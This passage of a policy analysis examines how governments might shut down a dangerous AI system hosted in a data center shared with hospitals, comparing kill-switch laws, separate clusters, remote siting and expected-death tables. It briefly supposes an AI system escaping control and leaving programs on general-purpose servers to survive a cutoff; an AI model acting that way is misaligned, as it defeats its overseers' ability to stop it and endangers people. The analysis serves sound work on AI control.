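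South Korea's law would help V the most if it applied in H, because V's hospitals are already in danger and H would not have to prove a breach of safety rules. If the shutdown would also cut off a hospital, the provider might argue that it had good cause to refuse. A separate cluster would make that argument much weaker.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when ordering a shutdown. They would also have had to be able to stop training a covered model and to shut down the model and every derivative they controlled. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators of computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model.

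The clause on infrastructure was a good idea but a weak safeguard, because a developer could have considered the harm to hospitals and gone ahead without trying to reduce it. The developer also would not usually have known which hospitals rented machines in the same building.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes a similar duty to consider critical infrastructure. It goes further by listing, among the possible measures, the transfer of dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the government could order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The ten deaths in V would meet that threshold if deaths abroad counted. But the order would go to the company operating the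 AI, not to the data center provider.

None of the laws in Perez's survey covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI system runs on. Perez therefore proposes emergency powers over the companies that control this infrastructure. An order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and expire after a short time unless renewed. H could adopt such a law alongside a requirement for separate clusters. Without separate clusters, the provider might be unable to both obey the order and protect its other tenants.

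Human rights law may give H a reason to prepare. Druzin and colleagues also base the duty to regulate AI on the right to life. Their argument is about harm from AI, but H would have the same reason to protect patients from a shutdown it could foresee.

### Moving AI sites away from cities

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend building large AI data centers in remote places, as governments did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city. They expect rival governments to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country a decisive advantage. They also suggest inspections to help governments distinguish such a project from a data center that only runs consumer services.

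Building a data center far from homes protects local residents, but not patients whose hospital rents machines there. If H moved the whole site to a desert, V's power cut would still be expected to kill 60 people. To protect the patients, H would have to move the AI cluster and leave the hospitals' servers behind. Moving the cluster would be easier if it were used to train a model than if it ran one that has to answer users without delay.

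A remote AI site could also be easier to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that satellites could easily spot a lone government compound in the desert and that rivals might strike it first. Burying the site would be a poor solution because of the delay and expense. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars.

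H might prefer to keep hospitals beside the AI cluster because their presence makes an attack harder to justify. But this would use patients to shield a company's equipment, and it would conflict with a warring state's duty to separate military systems from civilian ones where feasible. Isolating a civilian site also does not make it a lawful target. H could give V less reason to bomb the cluster by making it easy to switch off without force.

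### When AI runs the hospital's own services

If a hospital uses the dangerous AI system to read scans or check prescriptions, even V's narrowest measure will stop those services, and no wall or circuit breaker can prevent that. Perez notes that banks and hospitals rely on AI developers more completely than airlines relied on aircraft makers. A hospital cannot inspect a model the way an airline's engineers can inspect an aircraft.

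The hospital can still prepare to lose the AI system. Switching to an earlier version would be quick, but that version might have the same dangerous flaw. A model from another developer, running at another site, would be safer but more expensive. For the most urgent tasks, staff should be able to work without AI, and they will need regular practice as they come to rely on it. A payment company could fall back on simple fixed rules for approving small transactions.

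### V's options with a separate cluster

Suppose H has required the AI cluster in the example to have its own power, network and control plane, so V can now cut off the cluster alone. This would miss any programs the AI system had left on general-purpose servers, so suppose each measure is 5 percentage points less likely to work than the same measure against the whole site. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that an undiscovered shared connection would cause the whole site to fail. The last column adds standby systems that prevent nine out of ten deaths.

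| V's option | Chance of stopping the AI system | Expected deaths, shared site | Expected deaths, separate cluster | Expected deaths, separate cluster and standby systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machines through the provider | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the cluster's connectivity | 85% | Not possible | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Cut the cluster's power | 90% | Not possible | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Cut the site's connectivity | 90% | 20 | 20 | 2 |
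| Cut the site's power | 95% | 60 | 60 | 6 |

If the AI system would otherwise kill 50 people, cutting the whole site's power would cause more deaths than it prevented. Cutting only the cluster's power would, on average, prevent 45 deaths and cause 0.6. Separating the cluster's power supply from the rest of the site's therefore gives V a proportionate way to act, where previously the only measure with a 90% chance of success would have killed 20 people.

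Separation also makes the broad measures harder to justify. Without a separate cluster, V could defend cutting power to the whole site when the AI system would kill 500 people and nothing less would work. With a separate cluster, the site-wide cut would prevent only 25 more deaths and cause about 59 more. It would reduce total deaths only if the system threatened more than about 1,190 people. If hospitals also had standby systems, that threshold would fall to about 120, so the cut would be easier to justify.

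The legal grounds would change too. A remote power cut to the cluster that damaged nothing and had a 99% chance of harming no patients would be much less likely to count as force. V might then be able to rely on the plea of necessity, because T's hospitals would keep running and the cut would probably not seriously impair essential interests. V would still have to meet the plea's other conditions. If H itself ordered a shutdown that disconnected every tenant, a court could ask why it had not used the switch for the cluster.

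A government that expects almost no deaths may be tempted to act on weaker evidence, so H should require the same proof of danger before anyone uses the switch. A false alarm would still stop the developer's work and any outside services that depend on its models.
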